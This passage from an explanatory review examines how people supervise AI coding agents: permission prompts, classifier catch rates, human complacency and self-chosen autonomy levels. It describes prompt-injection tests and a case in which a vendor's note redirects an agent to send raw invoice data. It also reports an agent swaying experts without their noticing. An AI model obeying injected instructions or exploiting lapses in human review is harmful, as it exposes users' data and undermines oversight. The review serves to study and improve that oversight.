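However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of that command at random. If it didn't, people who clicked quickly may have received more prompts and made up more of the late group. If careful testers refused 25% of dangerous commands and hasty testers refused 5%, however many prompts they had seen, a group that was 60% careful would refuse 17% and an entirely hasty group would refuse 5%. Such complete sorting is unlikely, so habituation probably explains part of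 the 12-point decline, but it may not explain all of it.

### Low stakes and unknown commands

The testers had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs, and many may have assumed that the environment was disposable. If so, approving everything at a glance could have been sensible. Someone whose own unsaved work is at risk would probably read more closely. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being watched, which often makes people more careful than usual.

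Low stakes could make people try less hard but wouldn't affect the classifier, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to people. To close the 75-percentage-point gap, though, greater motivation would have to raise the human catch rate more than sixfold.

Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, so the 13.6% refusal rate for dangerous prompts is hard to interpret. Someone who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would get the same result. In real use, Claude Code users refuse about 3% of prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts at about that rate, they were about four and a half times as likely to refuse a dangerous one, which would mean that some of them noticed the danger.

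A catch rate of 13.6% is also slightly below the roughly 17% that manual approval needs to break even with bypass mode in the cost model's middle case.

The choice of commands also matters. Anthropic describes them as clearly dangerous but hasn't published them or said how many different ones there were. If the 1,053 sessions shared 20 commands, auto mode's 89% would be much weaker evidence than 937 successes on different commands. Obvious dangers also favor auto mode because Anthropic designed its classifier to block irreversible and destructive actions. Auto mode missed far more on the deliberately ambiguous tasks that Ji and colleagues used.

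### Classifier catch rates in other tests

The safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. According to Anthropic, the classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements. Anthropic had seen some of these attacks while making the improvements, but the classifier also improved on a separate set that Anthropic had never seen. In that set, it caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and began to miss about 2% of those it had previously caught.

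Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested agents against prompt injection, which hides hostile instructions in content that an agent reads. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but on average only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode. The classifier had almost nothing to catch because the models resisted nearly all the attacks by themselves.

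The results for OpenAI's Codex are more informative about the effect of a reviewer. Attacks on the model GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time under Full Access and 5.83% under Auto-review, Codex's classifier-reviewed mode. The safer setting prevented about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The sandbox, which Full Access turns off, may account for some of this reduction. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

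### When the prompt leaves out what matters

Even attentive users can misjudge an action if the prompt omits relevant information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that uninformative prompts had contributed to 31 of them. These prompts displayed a command but not its effect on files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that script to run.

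Hossain and colleagues studied a harder version of this problem, in which a request looks harmless because the evidence against it lies in earlier steps. In their example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a user who sees only this request cannot tell that it breaks the original instruction.

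Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the approval prompt with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each version. Every participant judged 12 requests, six harmless and six that violated the user's instructions, for a total of 960 decisions. The first version was a short description of the action. The second added details such as the exact file and recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but organized them around the action's consequence. In the invoice example, participants read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approving the request would send it to the auditor.

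| What the prompt contained | Violating requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Description and exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, instructions and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized by consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

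Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organizing it by consequence is less certain. After adjustment, people approved violating requests at a rate 7.9 percentage points lower with the fourth version than with the third, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so there may have been no effect. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people made seven wrong approvals out of 30 with each version.

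Better prompts also take longer to read. At the cost model's $60 an hour, the fourth version costs about $0.28 more per decision than the first. It also leads people to refuse more harmless requests, which adds about $0.29 if each mistaken refusal costs $5. The catch rate rises by about 31 percentage points, so the longer prompt is worthwhile when the expected loss per action is above about $1.86. It would cost more than it saved in the model's middle case, where the expected loss is $1, but would save far more than it cost with production access, where the loss is $100. A tool could reasonably reserve detailed prompts for the few actions that can do serious damage.

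Catch rates would probably be lower in everyday use. Half of the requests in this experiment were violations, which gave participants a reason to keep looking. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare.

A clearer display can also give people false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an agent's steps made users more confident, especially when they were wrong. The paper suggests that a prominent row of green checkmarks may have contributed, because some marked unmet requirements as met. In Hossain and colleagues' study, confidence tracked accuracy slightly better with the consequence-based prompts than with the full log, but all the consequence statements were true. They say a future study should include false ones.

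They also tested the software that would produce these statements. It tracks where the data in each file came from and doesn't use a language model to judge requests. On a separate set of cases, it flagged 89.2% of 120 violations and raised false alerts on five of 120 harmless requests. It did better on violations visible in the request itself (95.0%) than on those that depended on earlier steps (86.2%), so the missing history makes detection harder for software as well as for people.

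### Checking the agent's work

Users who let an agent run without approval prompts often rely on reading its results afterwards. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants ran tests and inspected the agent's output, but often didn't run the one check that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident across tasks, although they found far more defects in some than in others.

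People also rarely seem to notice when an attacker has taken control of the agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that 8.6% of 303 participants noticed such an attack.

Experts may follow an agent even in decisions they regard as their own. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal analysis work with Claude Code on an evaluation of an invented farm cooperative's advisory program. The work involved four choices about method, each with two defensible options. One choice was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would argue for, and participants didn't know this.

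Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if its view had no influence. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. That is a weakness, but the effect is so large that the researchers' decisions during the analysis are unlikely to have created it.

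Both options were reasonable, and an analyst with no strong view can sensibly accept a good argument, so the 86% is not an error rate. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) discusses what the trial means for human oversight. One consequence is that people who don't realize how much an agent has influenced them will overestimate their own supervision. They may then choose an autonomy setting that depends on independent judgment they aren't exercising.

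### Three ways of giving permission

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided how people would supervise the agent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) let some participants set their own rules. The 113 participants worked outside the software industry and supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

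The first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions run and sent the other ten to the user for approval. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

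People who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of the seven unrequested actions. The rate was 53.9% with the AI model and 39.6% (97 of 245) with users' own rules. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, the difference between users' own rules and approval of every action remained statistically significant, but the difference between users' own rules and the AI model did not.

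The model sent all seven unrequested actions to the user, so the 53.9% also measures human refusals. It cut the number of prompts from 18 to ten, but people refused no more of the actions that mattered. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so reducing prompts might still help in a long coding session.

Yan first assigned participants randomly to one of the three systems, but later recruited people only for the group with its own rules, which had fewer participants than the others. The later recruits might have differed from the earlier ones, so Yan repeated the analysis without them, and the difference between groups remained. The group with its own rules, reduced from 35 people to 16, blocked 25 percentage points less than the group asked to approve every action, compared with 20 points in the full sample.

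Another possible problem with the first sample is that 34, 44 and 16 people used the three systems, a split that would be unusual if people were equally likely to be assigned each one. Some people may have quit when asked to set rules, and those who stayed may have been less cautious or more patient.

The human refusal rates differ widely between the experiments:

| Experiment | Supervision | Planted requests | Share refused by people |
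| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Command in a permission prompt | One per coding session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Short description | Six of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Description organized by consequence | Six of 12 | 75.8% |
| Yan | Plain-language description of every action | Seven of 18 | 59.6% |

Refusals were much more common where bad requests were frequent, but the experiments also differed in other ways. Yan's participants read "Permanently delete an old work timesheet" instead of a shell command, and judging such requests was their only job. Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding work done, which is closest to a developer's situation. For coding agents, 13.6% is therefore probably a better starting estimate than the higher figures, even though the stakes in Anthropic's test were low.

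Yan's rates also depend on whether people wanted an action, not just on whether they noticed that it was unrequested. Among people who were asked to approve each action, 30 of 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many of them may have been glad of it.

### The rules people set for themselves

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Choosing "ask" postponed the decision until the assistant was about to act. When asked, participants approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions (133 of 199). People who were asked about every action approved only 40% of the same kinds of unrequested action.

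The comparison is not quite fair, because "never" rules had already blocked 31 actions that people would probably have refused. But the overall 39.6% includes those 31 and is still well below the 59.6% in the group without rules. Yan could not determine why people with rules approved more. Setting the rules may have made them feel they had already taken precautions.

For private information, 23 of 35 participants chose the rule "ask", ten chose "never" and two chose "allow". When the assistant later asked to read bank transactions or private messages, the 23 who chose "ask" approved 32 of 46 requests. "Never" would have blocked all 46 without disrupting any task. But participants couldn't have known that in advance, and elsewhere "never" blocked 11 actions that the tasks required.

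Some participants also approved things they had said they didn't want. Before the simulated day, they answered questions about similar situations. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" was later prompted about a matching action, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, since a $12 insurance policy may seem more reasonable than optional purchases in general. Or the prompt may have led them to approve something they still didn't want. If so, "ask" was a poor choice for them, because it protects people only if they refuse unwanted actions when prompted.

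Participants could not have learned this from their own impressions, because they reported high control under all three systems and none of their ratings differed reliably between the group with its own rules and the others. People with their own rules spent an average of 129 seconds on permissions, including the time to set the rules, compared with 142 seconds for those who approved every action. This difference could be due to chance, but the time saved might grow with longer use because people set the rules only once.

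Yan's experiment comes closest to testing a choice of autonomy setting, since "allow", "ask" and "never" resemble the allow rules, prompts and deny rules of a coding agent. But participants could not choose among the three systems, and Yan didn't measure how well each person refused bad requests before they set their rules. The experiment therefore can't show whether the people who chose "ask" were the ones who were good at refusing. The participants were also not developers, and no real money or data was at risk.

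In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals with varying expertise in data science chose how much of a hiring assessment to delegate to an agent. Those who delegated more completed more of it but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often limited what they delegated, split the task into parts and checked the agent's output, though they finished less. In this small group, the people who delegated most were apparently not the ones best able to check the result. But all of them used the same tool, and the errors were in data analysis, so the study can't show whether developers who choose bypass mode are worse at spotting a dangerous command.

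## Laboratory studies of automation complacency

Decades before coding agents existed, researchers studied how people supervise reliable machines, mostly in control rooms and simulated cockpits. As in the approval experiments, the researchers set the level of automation, so the studies measured how well people supervised, not which level they would have chosen.

### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

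Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, considered industrial plants in which a computer controls the process and an operator watches for trouble. A designer who distrusts operators automates as much as possible and leaves them the remaining tasks, usually monitoring the computer and taking over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that people would struggle to do either well.

Monitoring is hard partly because so little happens. Bainbridge cited Norman Mackworth's experiments on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for infrequent signals. The experiments indicated that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a nearly unchanging source of information for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a written log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Developers can presumably also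 click "approve" without noticing what they are approving.

Bainbridge considered another difficulty more serious. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't check those decisions as they happen and can judge only whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Asking a user to double-check Claude Code's classifier poses a similar problem, because the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than Anthropic's human testers did. Checking the agent itself is easier, since a developer who couldn't write a fix as fast as the agent may still see that a deletion command names the wrong folder.

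Taking over from an automated system requires skill and knowledge of the current situation. Skills fade without practice, and knowledge of the situation takes time to build. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Similarly, a developer who returns to an agent after an hour will find it hard to judge a request to delete a folder called `build-old` without knowing what the agent put there. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

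### The flight-simulation experiments

Bainbridge's paper was mostly argument. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) tested part of that argument with 24 adults and a simple flight simulation. Participants had three tasks on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centered, switched pumps to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, and supervised a computer that monitored four gauges.

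The pointer on one of the gauges shifted away from its normal position sixteen times every ten minutes. The computer usually detected the shift, turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the computer missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

The researchers varied the computer's reliability. In every ten-minute block, it caught 14 of the 16 faults for some participants and nine for others. For the rest, it alternated between those two levels each block. All participants knew that the computer was imperfect and that they had to catch what it missed, but the researchers told them to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks. The experiment lasted four half-hour sessions, and the computer caught no faults in the last 20 minutes.

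During the first ten minutes, people whose computer had constant reliability found about the same share of the faults it missed as people whose computer had alternating reliability. The alternating group did significantly better in every later block. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. The constant group improved once the computer stopped working altogether but never caught up. Both groups had detected most faults when they monitored the gauges by hand, so the constant group's problem was probably attention rather than ability.

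The computer's reliability made no significant difference within the constant group. People who had to catch seven faults per block were about as inattentive as those who had to catch two, although an experiment this small could easily have missed a moderate difference. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that constancy would matter, reasoning that people form an early opinion of a machine that always behaves the same way and then stop revising it.

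Moray and Inagaki would count neglecting the gauges as complacency only if people checked them less often than was best. The instructions gave priority to the other tasks, so neglecting the gauges could have been sensible. But the alternating group caught more faults without doing significantly worse at the joystick or fuel tasks, so the constant group could apparently have watched the gauges more closely with little harm to those tasks.

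Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments on such a simulation with 40 participants. After about 20 minutes, people were again much worse at detecting failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently in both conditions. In this setting, constant reliability therefore produced complacency only when people also had other tasks.

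Developers often have other work while an agent runs, but a permission prompt stops the agent until somebody answers. Participants could miss a faulty gauge by never looking at it, so the gauge task is closer to watching an agent's output in bypass mode or classifier-reviewed mode than to manual approval.

### Experts, practice and instructions

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explains complacency mainly in terms of attention. When manual tasks compete with an automated one, people shift their attention to the work that seems to need it. The review found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

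Parasuraman and Manzey also discuss *automation bias*, a tendency to rely on an automated aid's advice instead of checking for oneself. This can cause a commission error, in which someone follows wrong advice, such as a developer running a harmful command because the agent recommended it. It can also cause an omission error, in which someone fails to act because the aid gave no warning, such as a developer overlooking a leaked password because the classifier did not flag it. They concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent this bias and that it can affect teams too.

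If that applies to coding agents, telling developers to read every prompt carefully will achieve little. Experiencing failures may help more, but the benefit may be limited, because the constant group in the flight simulation still did worse after the computer had failed completely. Hearing about other people's failures may help even less, since the developers in Wu's survey who knew of incidents did not report reviewing more closely than the others.

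### Rare targets

In the flight simulation, the automation missed at least two faults every ten minutes, and participants had to find them. In the cost model's example, only one agent action in 10,000 is harmful, and research on visual search suggests that harmful actions this rare are harder to detect.

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search images somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment in 2007 with 20 young adults, who looked for a tool among pictures of toys, clothes and other objects. Half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

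| Experiment | Share of images with a target | Targets missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner | 50% | 7% |
| Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner | 1% | 30% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 50% | 10% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 10% | 19% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 2% | 31% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed | 50% | 4% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed | 10% | 10% |
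| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed | 2% | 10% |

Without corrections, the results closely matched the earlier experiment, but with corrections, rarity no longer had a statistically significant effect. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the rare tool but had fallen into a rhythm of answering "absent" and pressed the key too soon. People answered in under three seconds on average, and they were faster when they missed a tool than when they correctly detected one.

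Slips of this kind can't explain every miss. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, participants searched for a target that appeared on either 10% or 50% of trials. After a quarter of the searches, they reported whether they had been thinking about the task or about something else. The study attributes most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. A chance to correct the last answer wouldn't help with these misses, because it only helps people who notice the target a moment too late.

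The rarity of targets can affect radiologists, although Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hasty answers mattered much in radiology, where a reader typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites experiments in which trained radiologists and airport security officers also missed more targets when targets were rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards become rare.

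Detection can get much worse at frequencies well below 1%. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) found that detection fell by about the same number of percentage points with each tenfold drop in a target's frequency. The data came from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Detection depended on how often each kind of item appeared. This is discouraging for command review, because harmful commands take many forms and each form is rarer than harmful commands as a whole.

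These results cast doubt on the cost model's assumption that a user's catch rate doesn't depend on how often the agent does harm. Suppose a developer catches 92% of harmful actions when 1% of actions are harmful, but only 27% when 0.15% are. If the agent improved from the first rate to the second, the damage would rise slightly, because about 11 harmful actions per 10,000 would get through instead of eight. An agent that did harm only once in 10,000 actions would still be safer, even if the developer never checked its work. The exact figures don't carry over from players in a game to developers, but users can catch a smaller share of harmful actions when the agent is better.

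Remedies for missing rare targets have had limited success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that improved detection was inserting short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people got feedback on their answers. It also increased false alarms, which in a coding session would mean refusing more harmless commands.

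An employer could similarly plant harmless test commands among real ones. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

### What more automation gains and costs

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend the view that more automation improves routine work but leaves people worse off when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which is higher when a machine does more of a task, for example by choosing an action instead of only displaying information.

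In 2014 members of the same group combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average rank correlation between the degree of automation and performance was 0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when people had to take over after a breakdown. Workload tended to fall as automation increased, and so did *situation awareness*, a person's knowledge of what a system is currently doing.

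There is less evidence that more automation worsens performance when the automation fails than that it improves routine performance. Only nine of the experiments measured performance after a failure, and five of them found that it worsened with more automation. The loss looked much larger when the automation moved from analyzing information to selecting actions, with a correlation of −0.90, but this figure apparently comes from just two experiments. Coding agents go further, since they both select actions and carry them out.

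After these breakdowns, people knew they had to do the task by hand, and the researchers measured how well they did it. The closest equivalent in programming is a developer who must repair a large change after the agent gets stuck, not one who faces a dangerous permission prompt. The loss of situation awareness is more relevant to approving commands, because a developer who has lost track of the session may not know what a command will affect.

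Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning dispute that the effect extends to complex work. In an earlier exchange, they argued that complex technological systems differ from simple ones in kind and not just in degree, so researchers can't predict how people will perform in a power station from simple laboratory tasks. They then tested the prediction with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control-room simulator. They reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) that with more automation, situation awareness rose and the crews handled failures no worse.

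The automation in this experiment was a computer system that helped crews carry out written procedures. Wickens and colleagues replied that this system never failed. It kept assisting the crew when a valve in the plant failed, so more automation might well have helped. They also objected that situation awareness was measured by asking operators which readings were important, not what the readings were. The experiment did not measure routine performance, and with eight crews per condition it may have been too small to detect a loss. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt less involved when the system did more.

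The objection about the valve matters most for coding agents. An agent that helps a developer investigate a crashed server resembles the nuclear procedure system because the fault is outside the agent, but when an agent proposes deleting the wrong database, the agent itself has failed. The nuclear results give a reason to expect good supervision in the first case and little reason to expect it in the second.

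Wickens and colleagues concede, however, that their meta-analysis included few real operators in complex settings, and describe the question as open. Most of the participants were students. An experienced developer who knows a project well could plausibly retain more awareness than a student in an unfamiliar simulation, though the 2010 review gives no reason to think expertise removes complacency.

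### How far the results apply to reviewing an agent's work

Developers who supervise agents normally face rare failures and competing tasks, and these conditions are often more extreme than in the laboratory. Even the more reliable computer in the flight simulation missed a fault every five minutes on average, while a developer in the cost model's example can go months without encountering a harmful action.

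Developers usually have more time than the participants did. Someone watching a gauge had ten seconds to react, but a permission prompt stays on the screen until the user answers it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between classic vigilance experiments, where signals soon disappear, and radiology, where an image remains until the radiologist moves on. Bainbridge thought that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. A developer can use the extra time to reread a command, open the script it runs or ask the agent what it will delete.

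Extra time helps people only if they use it. Participants who searched for rare tools could also look for as long as they liked, but they missed 31% of the tools when they could not correct their answers. Users have less time to check output that scrolls past while an agent works.

The clearest advantage of code review is that developers can undo mistakes. A developer who accepts a bad edit and notices a minute later can usually restore the old version from Git, much as Fleck and Mitroff's participants could reverse their last answer. Commands are harder to undo, because many run as soon as the user approves them and Git can't reverse everything they do.

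Recognizing the problem is harder in code review than in most of these experiments. Participants who look at the right gauge can see its pointer is off-center, and they can easily tell a hammer from a toy. A dangerous command may look ordinary even to someone who studies it, as `prisma migrate diff` did before it erased a live database. The experiments mainly measure lapses of attention, so their results don't cover harmful actions that an attentive developer would approve.

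## Experiments in which people choose how much to automate

In some experiments, participants choose the level of automation and can change it as they work. These experiments study that choice rather than how people supervise automation, although a few also measured how well participants could do the task they kept or handed over. The tasks involved simulated factories, signal detection and image classification, not coding.

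### Trust minus self-confidence

In 1992 Lee and Moray studied people running a simulated pasteurization plant. Operators could control the plant by hand or leave it to automatic controllers, and they had to cope with faults. Lee and Moray proposed that the choice depended on operators' trust in the controllers and their self-confidence in running the plant manually. Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, and a joint paper in 1994 developed this idea into the rule that people tend to use automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and to work by hand when it doesn't.

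People automate a task when their trust in the automation exceeds their confidence in their own ability. They should automate it when the automation performs better than they do. They therefore choose correctly only if they are right about which performs better. Someone who knows exactly how good the automation is can still choose badly by misjudging their own skill.

Misjudging one's own skill does damage only when it changes the choice between manual and automatic control. Suppose the controllers handle 80% of faults correctly and every operator knows it. An operator who would handle 60% but expects to handle 90% takes over and loses 20 percentage points. An equally skilled operator who expects to handle 75% is also overconfident, but leaves the controllers on and loses nothing. An expert who would handle 95% but expects to handle only 70% also leaves them on, and loses 15 points. Misjudgment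 is most likely to change the choice when operator and controllers are about equally good, but then a wrong choice makes little difference.

The relevant skill for users of a coding agent is catching harmful actions. Overestimating this skill can lead to large losses, as it did for the user in the cost model who expected to catch 90% of harmful actions but caught 5%. Developers may be especially prone to this mistake if they assume that being good at writing code makes them good at judging commands.

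Trust can also mislead people. In two other experiments with a simulated process, any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced operators' trust, even when the incompetence didn't affect the system's overall performance. The rule also leaves out task difficulty, which Patton (2023) examined alongside trust and self-confidence in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*.

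### People settle on one level

Researchers call automation *adaptable* when the operator decides how to divide the work and can change the division during the task. The autonomy settings of coding agents fit this description. Sauer, Chavaillaz and colleagues ran a series of experiments on adaptable automation with a simulated process-control system. *How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation* (2017) combines five experiments in which 154 participants could choose among up to six levels of automation. About 95% used one preferred level more than half the time. Participants strongly favored intermediate levels over the extremes. Most of them seldom switched levels, and when they did, they usually moved only a short way up or down the scale.

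Keeping one level is sensible if conditions stay the same, but people also switched little in an experiment where conditions changed. Forty participants trained for three hours with automation that was either completely or 50% reliable, then worked for two and a half hours with automation that was either completely or 60% reliable. Most chose a level at which the automation did most of the work but left the decisions to them. Preferences varied strongly, and experience in training made little difference to performance or complacency.

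Low reliability reduced participants' self-confidence as well as their performance, which could help explain why they seldom switched. If an unreliable machine lowers trust and self-confidence by similar amounts, the difference between them hardly changes, so Lee and Moray's rule predicts that people will not switch.

Stress had a clearer effect. 60 participants worked on a similar simulation in noise and in quiet, and they chose higher levels of automation in the noise, which partly protected their performance. Under the cost model, this adjustment makes sense if the automation is good, because a distracted person catches fewer harmful actions and finds each prompt more burdensome. A developer on a deadline may therefore be right to switch to a classifier, though switching to bypass mode with production access would be much harder to defend.

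The preference for keeping the final decision resembles manual approval, but a quarter of Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. Participants in an experimental session of a few hours may not have had time to tire of making the decisions. The large differences between operators resemble those in Wu's survey, where the autonomy granted varied far more between developers than between activities.

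### Choosing compared with an assigned level

The experiments provide little evidence that letting people choose how much to automate improves performance. Choice could help because people know things about themselves that a designer doesn't, such as how tired they are.

In one experiment, 36 people worked in both noise and quiet using one of three systems. The first let them set the level of automation, the second changed it in response to events, and the third changed it in response to their performance. None of the systems clearly produced better performance, though groups of about 12 people are too small to reveal modest differences. People who set the level themselves managed the system more actively and felt more self-confident. The performance-based system left people more tired and anxious. Choosing the level therefore had some benefits, but becoming more self-confident without performing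 better could lead people to make worse choices later.

Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, compared four ways of running a simulated chemical plant:

- In the manual version, the operator did everything.
- In the intermediate version, the computer suggested actions, the operator picked one and the computer carried it out.
- In the adaptable version, the operator could hand any of four tasks to the computer, much as allow rules let a developer hand over certain kinds of command.
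- In the automatic version, the computer did everything while the operator monitored it.

A first experiment with 101 students found no difference between the intermediate and adaptable versions. Le Blanc and colleagues suspected that the students had too little training and too much to do, and that the simulation was too simple. In a second experiment, the adaptable version worked better than the intermediate one during routine operation, where automation already does well, but participants were no better at handling faults or at knowing what the plant was doing.

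Signal-detection experiments were less favorable to letting people choose. In *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018) gave 303 students a questionnaire about attentional control, the ability to focus and to shift between tasks, and selected 18 with low scores and 18 with high scores. Lines flashed on a screen and tones sounded in earphones, and the students had to pick out the ones that lasted a fraction of a second less than the others. A computer that was right 90% of the time could help, and the students could choose among four levels of automation. At the lowest they worked alone, and at the highest the computer answered and they had three seconds to veto its answer.

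Students who reported poorer attentional control chose more automation. This is the best evidence in these experiments that people's choices reflect their abilities, since those who find a task harder have more to gain from help. But the questionnaire measured what students believed about their attention, so the result may show only that their choices matched those beliefs, whether or not the beliefs were accurate.

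In a second experiment, Thropp and colleagues assigned other students to a low or high level of automation. These students performed better than those who had been free to choose. Thropp and colleagues concluded that the control operators want "does not necessarily reflect their actual needs". The two groups were in separate experiments, so differences between the students might have contributed to the result.

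Choosing may itself also be a distraction. In another study, people who had to turn automation on by hand reported a higher workload than people whose system did it for them. To separate this burden from the quality of the choices, an experimenter could give each participant in a second group the same sequence of levels that someone in the first group had picked. The act of choosing would be the problem if the second group did better, and the chosen levels would be the problem if both groups did equally badly.

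In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) let operators of simulated uninhabited vehicles choose how much the automation revealed about its advice. More information helped people judge when to accept the advice, but people who chose the amount were no more accurate than people with a fixed amount. Yan's participants did worse when they wrote their own permission rules than when they approved every action. Across these tasks, people with a choice rarely did better than people with a reasonable fixed setting, and sometimes did worse.

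### Delegating images to an AI

*Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) describes delegation as giving a case to an AI when a person believes the AI can handle it more effectively or efficiently. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) tested how well people make that judgment in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*. They recruited 449 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person labeled 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing from ten options for each, and earned five cents per correct answer.

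Some participants labelled every image alone. The researchers told others how accurate an AI model was and let them press a button to give it an image. These participants still received five cents if the model was right. A third group also labelled every image, and the researchers used its answers to simulate an AI that delegated to people. The model labelled an image if its estimated chance of being right was at least 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone, and passed the rest to the person.

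| Arrangement | Images labelled correctly |
| --- | --- |
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that could delegate to people | 87.0% |
| Upper limit, if either a correct person or a correct AI is enough | 89.9% |

The option to delegate raised people's accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, they would have done better by delegating every image to the AI. Help from people raised the AI's accuracy by ten percentage points, even though they were less accurate than the AI. Only three of 146 human-AI pairs did worse than the AI alone.

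The researchers ran a second experiment with 453 people to find out why human delegation worked so poorly. Participants rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group received no advice. A second group learned the strategy of answering only when completely certain and delegating everything else. For a third group, the software applied this strategy automatically.

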